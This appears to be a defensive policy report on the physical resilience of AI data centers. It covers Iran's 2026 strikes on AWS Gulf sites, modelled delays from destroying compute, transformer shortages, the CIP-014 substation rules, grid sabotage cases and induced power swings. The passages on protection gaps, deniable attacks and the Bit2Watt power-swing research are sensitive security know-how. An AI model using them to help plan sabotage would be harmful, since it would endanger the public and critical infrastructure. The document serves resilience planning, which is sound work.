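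Training a model across several sites uses all the chips while reducing dependence on any one place. This is difficult because ordinary training requires the chips to exchange results at every step. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed having each group of chips train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups merge their changes. In their experiments, eight groups matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, and the method tolerated groups dropping out. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reported similar quality with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth on models with billions of parameters. These results are encouraging, but frontier models are much larger, and the method may not work as well for them.

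A developer that splits a training run across several sites must pay for long-distance links and guard more sites, and it may get slightly less computation from each chip. If one of four equal sites training synchronously fails, the run can restart from a checkpoint and continue at about three-quarters of its former speed, provided the remaining chips have enough memory.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

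The clearest recent evidence on repair times comes from Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Iran carried out the strikes openly, so they are evidence about damage rather than deniability. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency described the attack on the Bahrain site as deliberate.

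Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides its data centers into regions, each with at least three availability zones. A zone is a separate group of one or more data centers, and the zones in a region can take over from one another. They are all within 100 kilometers of each other, according to *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WTOP News. The zones are far enough apart that a fire in one would spare the others, but a war can disable several.

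According to Amazon Web Services' statement of 2 March, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), drones directly struck two facilities in the UAE, and a strike nearby damaged one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and in some cases water from fire suppression caused further damage. Two of the three UAE zones were badly impaired. The third kept working, though some of its services suffered because they depended on the other two.

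The failures affected rented computing, file storage, databases and the console customers use to manage their systems. Kahn reports outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* reports that AWS at first described the problem as a localized power issue, so even an open military strike briefly looked like an ordinary fault to customers.

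MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), the running log of a database company that relies on AWS, gives Amazon's first recovery estimate as at least a day. By 30 April, Amazon expected recovery to take several months. Dawn's *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) adds that AWS listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted at the time and had suspended billing there.

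In September, AWS said it could not restore access to Bahrain or to one of the three UAE zones, according to a Reuters story in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. AWS was replacing the affected equipment in the UAE and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. In late October, nearly eight months after the first strikes, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) still reported no restoration.

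Eight months doesn't show how long it takes to repair the damage from a single attack, because AWS lost a second Bahrain zone in April and Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's infrastructure there with cruise missiles in July (Aaj News, *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026). Bloomberg later used satellite images to confirm damage at two Bahrain sites, though not its extent, according to Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon*. The UAE outage is a somewhat better guide to the March damage, but the war affected recovery there too. Repair crews had to work in a conflict zone, and EnterpriseAM reports that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz delayed some data center construction in the Gulf. A company would probably repair similar damage faster in peacetime.

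Customers' losses depended heavily on where they kept their data. MongoDB expected little or no disruption for customers with working copies in unaffected zones or regions. By 1 April, its customers could no longer move or restore data that existed only in Bahrain. AWS had been urging customers to leave since March, and The Times of Israel reports that most did so before the second Bahrain zone failed. AWS tried every option but could not recover the data the others had left there. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports permanent data loss in the UAE as well. An AI developer that keeps all its checkpoints in one region runs the same risk.

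Ordinary cloud work is easier to move than frontier training because it consists of many separate jobs, which AWS could spread among other regions. A large training run needs closely connected chips, which other customers have usually already claimed. An AI developer can copy a checkpoint in minutes, so it might lose less data than Amazon's customers did, but it might wait longer for chips to resume training on.

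The UAE is considering spreading the data centers of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country, EnterpriseAM reports. The Times of Israel says the options also include underground and blast-resistant construction. Dispersal would reduce the damage from a single strike, but the Bahrain outage shows that it helps less when an attacker can hit several sites over a few months.

### Destroying most of a country's compute

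The Gulf strikes closed a handful of sites. A 2026 quantitative model of a far larger attack estimates how much destroying AI chips would delay the United States or China in reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The model starts from the effective compute that a country would need to train such a system. Effective compute combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, so halving the computing an algorithm needs for the same result doubles effective compute. The model also uses forecasts of the world's supply of AI chips and of software progress, along with an estimate of each country's share of the chips. In the software forecast, more compute speeds up research. The model then removes some of the country's chips on a chosen date and recalculates when the country would reach its goal. The delay is the difference between the original date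 for reaching the goal and the new one.

In the model, a single wave of attacks that destroys between 50% and 90% of a country's existing compute has very little effect, because the loss is fixed while each year's new chips add more compute than the previous year's.

A simpler calculation shows how much this result depends on growth. Suppose a country's compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, and construction continues on schedule after an attacker destroys a share *f* of it. After *t* years, the country has gᵗ − f times its pre-attack compute. It regains the pre-attack level when gᵗ − f = 1, which takes ln(1 + f)/ln(g) years.

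| Growth in compute | Time to regain the earlier level after losing 50% | After losing 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Triples each year | 4 months | 7 months |
| Doubles each year | 7 months | 11 months |
| Grows by 25% a year | 22 months | 35 months |

An attack that would briefly delay an industry during a construction boom could therefore set a slower-growing one back nearly three years. The model also assumes that the country keeps building as planned. Investors and insurers might well refuse to pay for new sites that could be destroyed too, and the government would then have to fund them. Evidence from the Gulf modestly supports the assumption that building would continue. EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects there has generally continued, despite bursts of fighting and a sharp rise in insurance costs. But one consultant it interviewed was waiting to see how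 the market would develop, and the Gulf has lost only a small part of its planned capacity.

Delays are longer when the attack also stops the supply of chips. In the model, the longest delay from attacks on chip production is nearly ten times the longest delay from a single wave against existing clusters. Attacks on chip production cause less delay once a country has installed most of the chips it needs. The model produces its largest delays when the attacker destroys 90% of existing compute and then 90% of new compute every month. The scenarios that hit existing clusters involve dozens of sites, too many to pass off as accidents. Attacks on chip production alone involve far fewer sites, but the loss of several advanced chip factories at once would also look deliberate. An attacker who wanted to preserve deniability would therefore have to do much less damage.

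In all these scenarios, the modelled attacks delay a country but don't stop it permanently, because a country determined to continue eventually replaces what it lost. In the model's summary, extensive attacks cause a delay of roughly one to five years, but its conclusions give a maximum of three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence. These figures are consistent if the longest delays come from earlier attacks, when the country still depends on chips that haven't been made yet. A single wave of attacks on existing clusters causes a delay near the bottom of the one-to-five-year range or below it.

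The three-year maximum also depends on rapid software progress. A country that has lost 90% of its compute and can obtain no new chips needs software ten times as efficient to regain its earlier effective compute. This takes 3.3 years if efficiency doubles every year, 2.1 years if it triples, and 5.7 years if it grows by half. Losing chips also slows software research, because researchers can run fewer experiments. In the model, AI systems increasingly speed up AI research, which makes late delays short. If that feedback were weaker than assumed, or needed more compute, the maximum would be longer than three years.

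A country can also recover by pooling its surviving compute. In the model, the government gives the leading AI company 90% of the surviving compute and 90% of any built later, and the company uses all of it for research and development. This nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on clusters and chip production. If the attack hits chip production alone, the leading company can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

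A rough example shows how much pooling can offset a loss. Suppose the leading company has 25% of the country's compute and, as the model assumes, uses 37% of that share to serve customers. That leaves it about 16% of the national total for research and development. If an attacker destroys half the country's compute and the government pools 90% of the rest for the company, it gets 45% of the original total, almost three times what it had for research before the attack. Even if the attacker destroys 90%, the company gets 9%, more than half of what it had for research.

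This probably overstates how useful the pooled chips would be, at least at first. They would come from many owners, differ in design and sit in scattered buildings, so the leading company could run experiments on them sooner than it could combine them for one large training run. The other owners would have to stop much of their own work, including services that the rest of the economy relies on.

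## Protecting substations, lines and on-site power

A developer can decide how many guards, spare parts and checkpoint copies to pay for at its own site. It has much less say over the nearby substation, which usually belongs to an electricity utility with many other customers.

The utility also has less to lose than the developer. Suppose a 750-megawatt site holds 20% of the compute of a developer whose total compute is worth $50 million a day. If the substation fails, the developer loses $10 million a day. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the utility loses about $1.1 million a day in sales, minus what it saves by not generating or buying that electricity. A wall around the transformers might therefore seem worth the money to the developer but not to the utility. The developer can offer to pay for it, but someone else would still own the land and maintain the equipment.

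HSToday's *Interdependency*, an article in a homeland security trade publication, shows the same mismatch in a sample risk register. The register rates a physical attack on the utility equipment behind a data center as medium likelihood, with high to extreme consequences, and assigns the risk to the utility. These ratings are the writers' judgment rather than a count of incidents. The article recommends named security contacts at the utility and the data center, joint exercises, and live sharing of alarms and voltage readings, most of which are cheap.

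Utilities differ greatly in how well they can protect themselves. Many large ones staff a security center around the clock, but a cluster in a rural area may depend on a small utility with hardly any security staff. The American Security Project reports that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, spent ten months inside the network of a small-town electricity and water department in Massachusetts. This is evidence of access rather than damage, but it shows that even a utility too small to defend itself well can interest a foreign state.

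Nobody can guard every mile of a transmission line, but lines are fairly quick to mend, and utilities get plenty of practice after storms. Substations are easier to fence, but they contain the equipment that takes longest to replace. HSToday points out that storms mostly bring down lines and small pole-mounted transformers, so a utility's good record after hurricanes is weak evidence of how it would cope with losing a large power transformer.

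### The wait for a new transformer

Average waits for transformers rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times*. In a later survey by the consulting firm, reported in POWER's *Transformers in 2026*, waits in the second quarter of 2025 averaged 128 weeks for power transformers and 44 weeks for switchgear. Generator step-up transformers, which raise the voltage of a power station's output for the transmission network, took 144 weeks. In May 2026, pv magazine cited PwC analysts who put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years.

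After an attack, AI companies would have to wait for replacement transformers in a queue they helped create. Demand for substation transformers more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, and data centers are among the main reasons. Imports can't easily relieve the shortage, because the United States already relies on them heavily. E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* cites a forecast that imports would supply 80% of the country's large high-voltage units in a single year.

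New transformer factories should help. POWER lists nearly $2 billion of investment in North American transformer plants since 2023, including a Siemens Energy factory in North Carolina that should start production in early 2027 and a Hitachi Energy factory in Virginia due by 2028.

Patrick Tarver, who owns a firm that brokers transformers, disputes that there is a shortage. He told POWER that he could deliver a standard substation unit 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the engineering drawings, and he blames the long waits on utilities that will only buy from manufacturers they already know. Tarver earns a margin on each sale, so he has a reason to sound confident, and his estimate leaves out the time before the drawings are approved. But he may be right that a buyer willing to consider unfamiliar manufacturers could save a year.

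The averages also describe routine orders. After an attack, a manufacturer might let one buyer jump the queue, or a utility might take a unit meant for another project. Planning for a two-year wait is therefore probably a little pessimistic for a single loss, though it would be more realistic if several sites lost transformers at once.

### Spares and who may use them

Keeping a spare transformer cuts the time to replace a damaged one from years to weeks. A transformer can weigh hundreds of tons, so moving and installing it takes special vehicles, permits and a skilled crew.

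US utilities share spare equipment in several ways. Under the Spare Transformer Equipment Program, which their trade association set up in 2006, members commit to keep a certain number of spares and to sell them to one another in an emergency. SpareConnect helps utilities find one another and arrange voluntary loans or sales. Several utilities also founded Grid Assurance, a company that stores equipment for subscribers to use after attacks, storms or earthquakes.

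Under its original terms, the 2006 program requires utilities to sell their spare transformers only after "deliberate, documented terrorism" disables a substation and the president declares an emergency. Sabotage that looks like an accidental transformer fire wouldn't meet that test. An obviously deliberate fire might not meet it either if it affected only one company's computers. The victim could still ask for help, but other utilities wouldn't have to sell their spares.

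All these arrangements were designed for utilities, so a developer that owns its substation probably needs its own spare or a contract with the local utility. Price is unlikely to be the obstacle, since even a $10 million spare would cost no more than one day of idle compute at the 750-megawatt site above.

Companies that share a store have to decide how many spares it should hold. Suppose a store serves ten transformers, each of which fails on average once in 100 years, and the store needs 128 weeks (2.46 years) to replace a spare it has handed out. The average number of spares on order, if the store never ran out, would be

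a = 10 × 0.01 × 2.46 ≈ 0.25

With one spare, the share of failures that occur when the store is empty is a / (1 + a), or about 20%. With two spares it is (a²/2) / (1 + a + a²/2), or about 2%, so the second spare is well worth having. Longer waits make every shared store less dependable. At the 50-week wait of 2021, a store with one spare would have been empty for only 9% of failures. The formulas assume that failures are independent, so they don't cover a series of attacks.

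### Metcalf, Moore County and Berlin

Real attacks on the grid have caused much shorter outages than the waiting times suggest. In April 2013, attackers damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, and repairs took 27 days, according to the Wall Street Journal in 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* (2018) describes the attack as a turning point, after which utilities across the country reorganized their physical security. The attack also led the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the US transmission network, to order the first mandatory standard for protecting substations.

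In December 2022, attackers damaged two substations in Moore County, North Carolina. About 45,000 people lost power for nearly five days, HSToday reports, and the authorities later ruled one death a homicide. The area had no quick way to get enough power by another route, so the outage was much worse than at Metcalf even though the damage was far less. That month, after reports of substation attacks rose, FERC ordered a review of the standard.

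Berlin has had several attacks on its power cables and lines. In September 2025, an arson attack in the south-east of the city cut off about 50,000 customers, some of them for around 60 hours. An anonymous statement named a nearby park of technology and arms companies as the target.

A second arson attack, on 3 January 2026, had an explicit connection to AI. It cut power to about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses in south-west Berlin, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*. About 10,000 households had power again within a day, but most customers waited until 7 January. Crews had to replace underground cables in frozen soil, according to CBS News' *Berlin mayor calls left-wing arson attack behind massive power outage terrorism*.

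The Vulkangruppe, a left-wing extremist group, claimed responsibility for the attack. It objected to fossil fuels and to the electricity that AI data centers use, and CBS News reports that it also wanted to cut off power to wealthy neighborhoods. Hospitals, care homes and ordinary flats lost power. The attack shows that hostility to AI can motivate serious sabotage of the grid, but it isn't evidence that the group could have found and stopped an AI cluster.

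Berlin's senator for economic affairs, Franziska Giffey, thought the attackers had probably used public data to choose the place, and she wanted security to take priority over transparency. The group replied that the cables were "not publicly documented". If that is true, withholding public data wouldn't have protected them. In July 2026 an expert commission called for more federal money for crisis preparation and a chief resilience officer for the city, according to InternetUA's *Масштабний блекаут у Берліні визнали наслідком терористичного нападу* (2026). The mayor said a package of 66 measures was already under way. An apparent arson still cut power in the Marzahn district in early October, and a previously unknown group claimed it, according to Steinmüller's *Stromnetzsabotage in Berlin* (2026).

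In all these cases customers got their power back within days, because the utility could reroute power, repair the damage or install parts it could get quickly. A cluster with five days of on-site supply could have kept running through the outages in Moore County or Berlin, but not through the 27 days of repairs at Metcalf if that substation had been its only source of power. These are only a handful of attacks, and at least some of the attackers wanted publicity. A state that wanted to cause a long delay might do more lasting damage.

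### What CIP-014 requires

The Metcalf attack prompted the physical security standard CIP-014. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that writes mandatory rules for the grid, drafted it after a March 2014 order, and FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* approved the first version. The current version, CIP-014-3, applies to companies that own transmission substations. It works in stages, and the early stages exclude most substations.

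The owner first identifies which substations are important enough to study. Those operating at 500 kilovolts or more qualify automatically. A substation between 200 and 499 kilovolts qualifies if it connects to at least three other substations and its lines total more than 3,000 points. Each line of 200 to 299 kilovolts counts for 700 points, and each line of 300 to 499 kilovolts counts for 1,300. Three 345-kilovolt lines to different substations are therefore enough, with 3,900 points. A few other substations qualify because grid planners or nuclear plants depend on them.

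The owner then assesses the risk by simulating the loss of each qualifying substation and checking whether it could cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures within an interconnection. An interconnection is a large region where all power stations run in step. The standard requires protection only for substations whose loss could have one of these effects, and for the control centers that operate them. Owners that found at least one such substation last time repeat the assessment every 30 months, and the rest repeat it every 60 months.

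An outside organization with experience planning transmission networks must check the assessment within 90 days. If the reviewer recommends adding or removing a substation, the owner must either do so or record a technical reason for refusing. If another company runs the control center, the owner must notify that company.

Next, the owner evaluates the threats to each critical substation, considering its weaknesses and past attacks on similar sites. It then has 120 days from the outside check to write a security plan. The plan covers how to deter, detect, delay and respond to intruders, whom to call in the police, and when the owner will finish any building work. The standard sets no minimum wall height or number of guards. Outside experts in physical security then review the threat evaluation and the plan. The owner can again reject the advice if it records why.

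This flexibility makes sense because substations differ so much, but it leaves a lot to the owner's judgment. Mejia notes in *Physical Security*, an article for the Texas grid's reliability monitor, that the threat evaluations and security plans in which owners exercise this judgment are a compliance priority for 2026.

### Whether a cluster's own substation counts

CIP-014, the physical security standard for the North American grid, usually doesn't cover a substation built for one customer. Such a substation often connects to only two lines, so it may never qualify for study. If it does, engineers assess whether losing it would destabilize the wider grid, and a cluster can lose all its power without that happening. Even an outage as large as the one in Moore County doesn't count if its effects stay local. A developer that owns its substation may also not be registered as a transmission owner,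 in which case the standard wouldn't require it to assess the site.

Some of the largest sites may be exceptions if they connect at 500 kilovolts or share a substation that many other customers need. Suddenly losing a gigawatt of demand could also disturb the grid, which is part of the wider problem of power swings from computing. Even then, the standard would protect the substation to prevent harm to the grid, and any benefit to the developer would be incidental. Owners keep the results confidential, so a developer may not know whether its substation is on the list.

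The 2026 revision changes little here. The *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator, explains that NERC thought the existing rules on which substations qualify were appropriate and chose not to widen them. But NERC found that owners carried out their risk assessments inconsistently, and that some couldn't justify their choices with adequate technical studies.

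The changes are mostly about those assessments. Papers for NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) set out the new duties:

- All owners would repeat the assessment every 36 months, whatever they found last time.
- Each owner would need a written method, with criteria for deciding when the loss of a substation is unacceptable.
- Engineers would have to simulate the first moments after an attack as well as the state in which the grid settles.
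- They would also have to consider substations close to the one under study, since one attack might affect both.
- Companies that own a substation jointly would have to agree who does what.

Owners resisted for a long time. Only 12% of the weighted vote supported the first draft in 2024, and some objected to the cost of more frequent studies for companies with no critical substations. Support reached 80% in the final ballot in June 2026. NERC's board adopted the standard on 17 June, and on 28 July NERC asked FERC to approve it. CIP-014-3 applies until the new version takes effect.

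The separate rules for large computing sites are unlikely to fill the gap soon. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (July 2026) gave NERC until 31 December to file a first set, but these rules concern keeping the grid stable when such sites connect to it. NERC's guidance on physical and cyber security for large loads is voluntary, and IFP's *Speed for security bargain for AI data centers* argues that binding standards are years away. IFP is a think tank campaigning for faster action, but the slow progress of CIP-014-4 gives its prediction some support.

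A utility and a developer could apply the same methods by contract. HSToday suggests using CIP-014's techniques at every critical facility that connects to a data center. The two companies would first agree on a design basis threat, a nuclear security term for a description of the attackers the defenses must withstand, including their motives and abilities. A utility might plan for thieves and vandals, while a frontier developer also has to consider a patient state that wants the damage to look like wear and tear. Walls do little against that kind of attacker, and good maintenance records and trusted repair crews would probably be more useful.

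### What each design protects against

No single measure covers every failure. Some prevent damage, some keep the power on during repairs, and stored spares only speed up repairs.

| Design | Failure it covers | For how long | New dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent grid feeds | Loss of one line or substation | Until the repair is complete, if either feed can carry the full load | The regional grid, and any equipment the feeds share |
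| Barriers and sensors | Intrusion on the ground, and the spread of fire between transformers | Long enough for guards or police to arrive | A quick response |
| Stored spare transformer | Loss of one matching transformer | Lasting, after some weeks of work | Heavy transport, a specialist crew and a safe store |
| Batteries | Brief interruptions, and the gap before generators start | Usually minutes, sometimes hours | Their control software and fire protection |
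| On-site generation with stored fuel | Loss of all grid power | Hours or days, until the tanks are empty | Fuel deliveries and generators that start reliably |
| Fully separate supply | Any grid failure | As long as fuel arrives and enough units work | Often one gas pipeline, and the site's own slow-to-replace machinery |

A second power feed gives much less protection if a single event can cut both. If each feed is out for 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both are out together for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each feed's downtime has a cause that affects both, such as a shared substation further up the line, that rises to about nine and a half hours. A developer should therefore trace both feeds well beyond its own fence, since they may meet there.

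Each feed also has to carry enough power on its own. If a site has two feeds that can each carry 60% of its load, it loses 40% of its power when one fails. That is fine for a developer that can pause some experiments, but not for one that has promised customers uninterrupted service.

Barriers and sensors protect a remote substation less well than a staffed site. If the nearest police station is an hour's drive away, an alarm mostly provides a record of what happened. Barriers also don't stop staff and contractors who have keys. According to the American Security Project, NERC rated insiders as the most serious threat in its January 2026 roadmap for security standards. Fire walls between transformers can stop a fire in one from destroying its neighbor, whether an outsider, an insider or an accident caused the fire.

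Batteries are better suited to saving work when power fails than to keeping a site running through a long outage. A one-gigawatt site needs about 170 megawatt-hours to run for ten minutes, which is ample time to save a checkpoint and shut down in an orderly way. Running for five days would take 120,000 megawatt-hours, 720 times as much.

Diesel stores far more energy in the same space, but a one-gigawatt site would still use about 6.5 million liters a day, since a generator burns roughly 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour. That is around 185 tanker loads a day, on roads that a storm or an attacker could close. An outage as long as Moore County's would require more than 30 million liters.

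A training site can greatly reduce the backup fuel it needs by letting the chips stop during an outage. If it powers only the controls, storage, network and enough cooling to protect the equipment, it might need 20 megawatts, or about 130,000 liters of fuel a day, which four tankers could deliver. In a five-day outage, the developer would lose five days of computing, but it would keep its checkpoints and could restart promptly. This seems the better choice for most training runs. But a cluster that also serves hospitals or the armed forces would need either much more fuel or enough capacity at another site.

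Gas turbines and engines can power the whole site for as long as gas arrives. Few sites can store much gas, so they depend on the pipeline as they would otherwise depend on the transmission line. A failure in either the gas or the electricity network can also spread to the other. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, power cuts stopped equipment that produced and moved gas, which left power stations with even less fuel. If a site's gas supplier relies on the same grid as the site, its supply is less independent than it seems. Turbines that can switch to stored diesel provide some protection, at least for a day or two.

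On-site generators can be as hard to replace as grid equipment. HSToday gives delivery times of two to five years for gas turbines and high-voltage transformers. Using smaller units reduces the spare capacity needed to cover a failure. A one-gigawatt site that runs on two 500-megawatt turbines needs a third to cover the loss of one, which adds 50% to its generating capacity. With ten 100-megawatt units, one spare adds only 10%. However, more units need more maintenance and usually use somewhat more fuel. If they share a control system or a gas pipe, one fault could stop them all.

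A site with a fully separate power supply does not depend on the grid, but it also cannot draw on other power stations when a generator fails, so it has to rely on its own spare units. It also has to match supply and demand from second to second by itself, which is difficult when the computing load changes quickly. Keeping a grid connection as a backup avoids the worst of these problems, but the site then depends again on a substation that the utility may have little reason to protect.

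Separating a cluster's power supply from the public grid also changes who an attack harms. When an attack in Berlin cut power to tens of thousands of residents, federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation within days. An attack on a cluster's private power plant might harm only its owner, which spares the neighbors but removes one reason for a foreign state to hold back.

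## Power swings caused by the computing itself

An AI cluster can damage its own power supply without anyone attacking it. Training makes the power demand of thousands of chips rise and fall sharply at the same time, and a site that runs on its own generators has no larger grid to absorb the swings.

### Why demand rises and falls together

A chip in a training job alternates between heavy calculation, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results with other chips, which takes much less. Because the chips work in lockstep, they all change over at about the same moment. If each of 100,000 chips changes its draw by 500 watts, the site's demand moves by

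100,000 × 500 W = 50 MW

Most data centers draw power more steadily because their servers handle unrelated requests, so the ups and downs largely cancel out. Suppose the same 100,000 chips switched between the two levels independently, each spending half its time at each level. Random variation in their total power grows only with the square root of the number of chips, so the total would typically stay within about 80 kilowatts of its average. When the chips switch in lockstep, the total moves 25 megawatts above and below the average, about 300 times as far.

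A 50-megawatt jump matters more on a smaller power system. It is about 0.05% of the load that PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and other mid-Atlantic states, was serving one morning in July 2026. At a site with 200 megawatts of its own generation, it is 25% of that generation.

When demand jumps, a generator slows slightly, because the extra electricity comes at first from the energy of its spinning parts. Its controls then add fuel. When demand drops, the generator speeds up. Each change twists the shaft a little, and enough small twists can crack the metal.

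Batteries can absorb the fast changes in power demand, but they wear out too. A battery that charges and discharges once a day goes through about 3,650 cycles in ten years. One that did so every minute would reach that number in two and a half days, although shallow cycles cause much less wear than full ones.

Repeated power swings can make generators and other equipment on the wider grid oscillate, much as small, well-timed pushes build up the motion of a pendulum. The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) lists a case from 2022–2023 in which the data center load of Dominion, a Virginia utility, oscillated for a sustained period. It classes the case as a grid disturbance, not an attack.

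### Damage without an attacker

In a 2026 investigation for Bloomberg, Malik interviewed more than three dozen power experts in the United States and Europe. Almost all said the physical stress on AI sites was evident. Several described small gas engines whose cranks had broken off. One unnamed person said that gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had developed cracks, and that the site had added batteries to reduce the strain. xAI's parent company, SpaceX, didn't respond to questions.

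Turbines have also cracked at much smaller data centers in the UK, according to the head of GeoPura, a company that supplies hydrogen for fuel cells that smooth the load. The Uptime Institute, which advises on data center standards, and others who work with operators told Malik that batteries installed to smooth the load have sometimes needed replacing within months or even weeks.

Several of the people Malik names sell equipment that would solve the problem, and Malik gives no count of failures. Hurried construction or poor maintenance may explain some of the damage. But people in different countries and different parts of the industry describe the same kinds of breakage, so it is quite believable that power swings break equipment, though it is much less clear how often.

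The losses could be large. Someone who finances data centers told Malik that some sites are running only about 80% of the time, which would mean 73 lost days a year. If such a site held 20% of a developer's compute, the developer would lose about 15 days of its total compute each year, roughly 40% of what it would lose if the site closed for six months. The 80% figure comes from one unnamed person, and power swings may be only part of the cause of the downtime.

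Designing for the swings in advance also takes time. The developer of a planned 2.67-gigawatt AI campus in West Texas allowed extra time for engineering, so power delivery will begin in 2028 instead of 2027.

NERC has found that grid planners often can't predict how data centers will behave. Malik reports that NERC reviewed more than 33 gigawatts of operating US data centers and judged that about three-quarters of their load models (the mathematical descriptions engineers use to simulate a site) could not adequately represent fast changes. In 2026 NERC also issued a level-three alert, its most serious kind, requiring large data centers to address the risks and respond by 3 August. NERC warned in a white paper that power swings from AI training could, in extreme cases, trigger cascading outages, according to IBTimes UK's *'Over-Revving the Engine'*.

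### The mass disconnections in Northern Virginia

Data centers can also disturb the grid by disconnecting from it all at once. On 10 July 2024, dozens of them in Northern Virginia did so, removing about 1,500 megawatts of load, nearly twice San Diego's average use.

A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a fault on one transmission line led data centers to move about 3,800 megawatts of load to backup power, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation for PJM (Wharton, 2026). *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that total load on PJM's grid fell in two waves, from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts.

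A line fault briefly lowers the voltage over a wide area, and data centers switch to backup power when it falls too far. Savalia (2026), a designer of data center power systems, points out in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that each site switched as its operator had configured it to. Because so many switched at once, power stations were suddenly producing more than customers were using. PJM recorded large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant harm to reliability.

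These events are weak evidence about AI training, because Northern Virginia's data centers mostly do ordinary cloud work and the trigger came from the grid. The computers may also have kept running on backup power, in which case their owners lost hardly any work. The events do show that a single ordinary fault can remove thousands of megawatts of demand within seconds. On a smaller or more heavily loaded grid, the imbalance could make power stations disconnect too, which would cut off the clusters' supply.

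### Research on deliberate swings

Two studies from 2026 examine whether someone could cause harmful swings on purpose. In *Bit2Watt*, Ji, Pan and Xu (2026), of Zhejiang University in China, argue that a customer who rents chips in a shared data center, with only the access that every customer has, could make the chips' power draw rise and fall in a way that disturbs the local power system. A leading hardware security conference accepted the paper, according to The Hacker News (2026).

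*AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (Yu, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) examines a microgrid, a small local power system, that supplies an AI data center from solar panels, batteries and a grid connection. In its attack scenario, an attacker sends computing-heavy requests to the AI service and also tampers with the inverters that connect the solar panels. The table separates each study's measurements from its simulations.

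| Test | Type of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, single chips | Measured | Ordinary software could make a chip's power draw rise and fall quickly |
| Ji and colleagues, a cluster of about 100 chips | Measured | When the voltage changed by more than 10%, the cluster's power changed by only about 1% |
| Ji and colleagues, six chips on an 8-kilowatt test grid | Measured | Some of the disturbance passed through the backup power unit and distorted the supply |
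| Ji and colleagues, a one-megawatt local network | Simulated | The network became unstable when all the chips acted in perfect unison |
| Ji and colleagues, a European transmission network | Simulated | A disturbance spread until most of the network had lost power |
| Yu and colleagues, a data center microgrid | Simulated, partly from measured data | Neither form of tampering was enough alone, but the two together caused instability at certain times |

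The measurements on the 100-chip cluster probably apply to real sites, because they reflect how server power supplies work. These supplies keep delivering the same power when the voltage drops, so they draw more current. The extra current pulls the voltage down further, which makes a weak local power network less stable. Software can almost certainly change how much power a chip uses, since ordinary training does so all the time.

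The simulated instability is much weaker evidence about a large AI site. Ji and colleagues assume that every chip changes its draw at exactly the same moment, and they say perfect alignment is still a challenge in practice. Their one-megawatt network has 125 times the load of their test grid, and a one-gigawatt site would have 125,000 times. Three-quarters of the simulated load comes from sources such as household appliances, which an AI campus doesn't have. The European simulation starts from a disturbance equal to a small percentage of the whole network's load, which is still several times what the largest AI site draws today.

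Yu and colleagues modeled the data center's electrical behavior from measurements at a university and simulated a load of only tens of kilowatts. Over five simulated days, the combined attack was reliably effective less than 1% of the time, in eight short periods. The simulated swings were also so extreme that real protective equipment would normally disconnect the inverters first. That would still cut off part of the site's power, but would look more like a sudden outage than the long oscillation in the simulation.

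An attacker also needs access. In the microgrid study, the attacker already controls the inverters' settings, and someone in that position may have simpler ways to do harm. Ji and colleagues' attacker needs only a customer account, which is a concern for companies that rent chips to the public. But a frontier developer often fills a whole cluster with its own work, so a stranger can't rent part of it. The more relevant threat there is an insider or intruder who can alter the training job, and neither study tested that case on a real cluster.

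Both studies mainly cover local power systems that rely heavily on inverters. Such systems have little of the spinning machinery that steadies a conventional grid. The findings therefore matter most for planned sites that would run largely on solar panels and batteries. Designers of these sites should test for the effects of these power swings before construction.

### Steadying the demand

Grid operators can limit how fast a site's demand may change. Alberta's operator allows 10 megawatts a minute, while Denmark's allows up to 60, according to Song and colleagues. Under the Alberta rule, a 50-megawatt change must take at least five minutes, and a one-gigawatt site needs at least an hour and 40 minutes to reach full power. A training job changes its demand far faster than that, so the site needs other equipment or software to comply. A limit also can't stop demand from collapsing when a site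 loses power or disconnects to protect itself.

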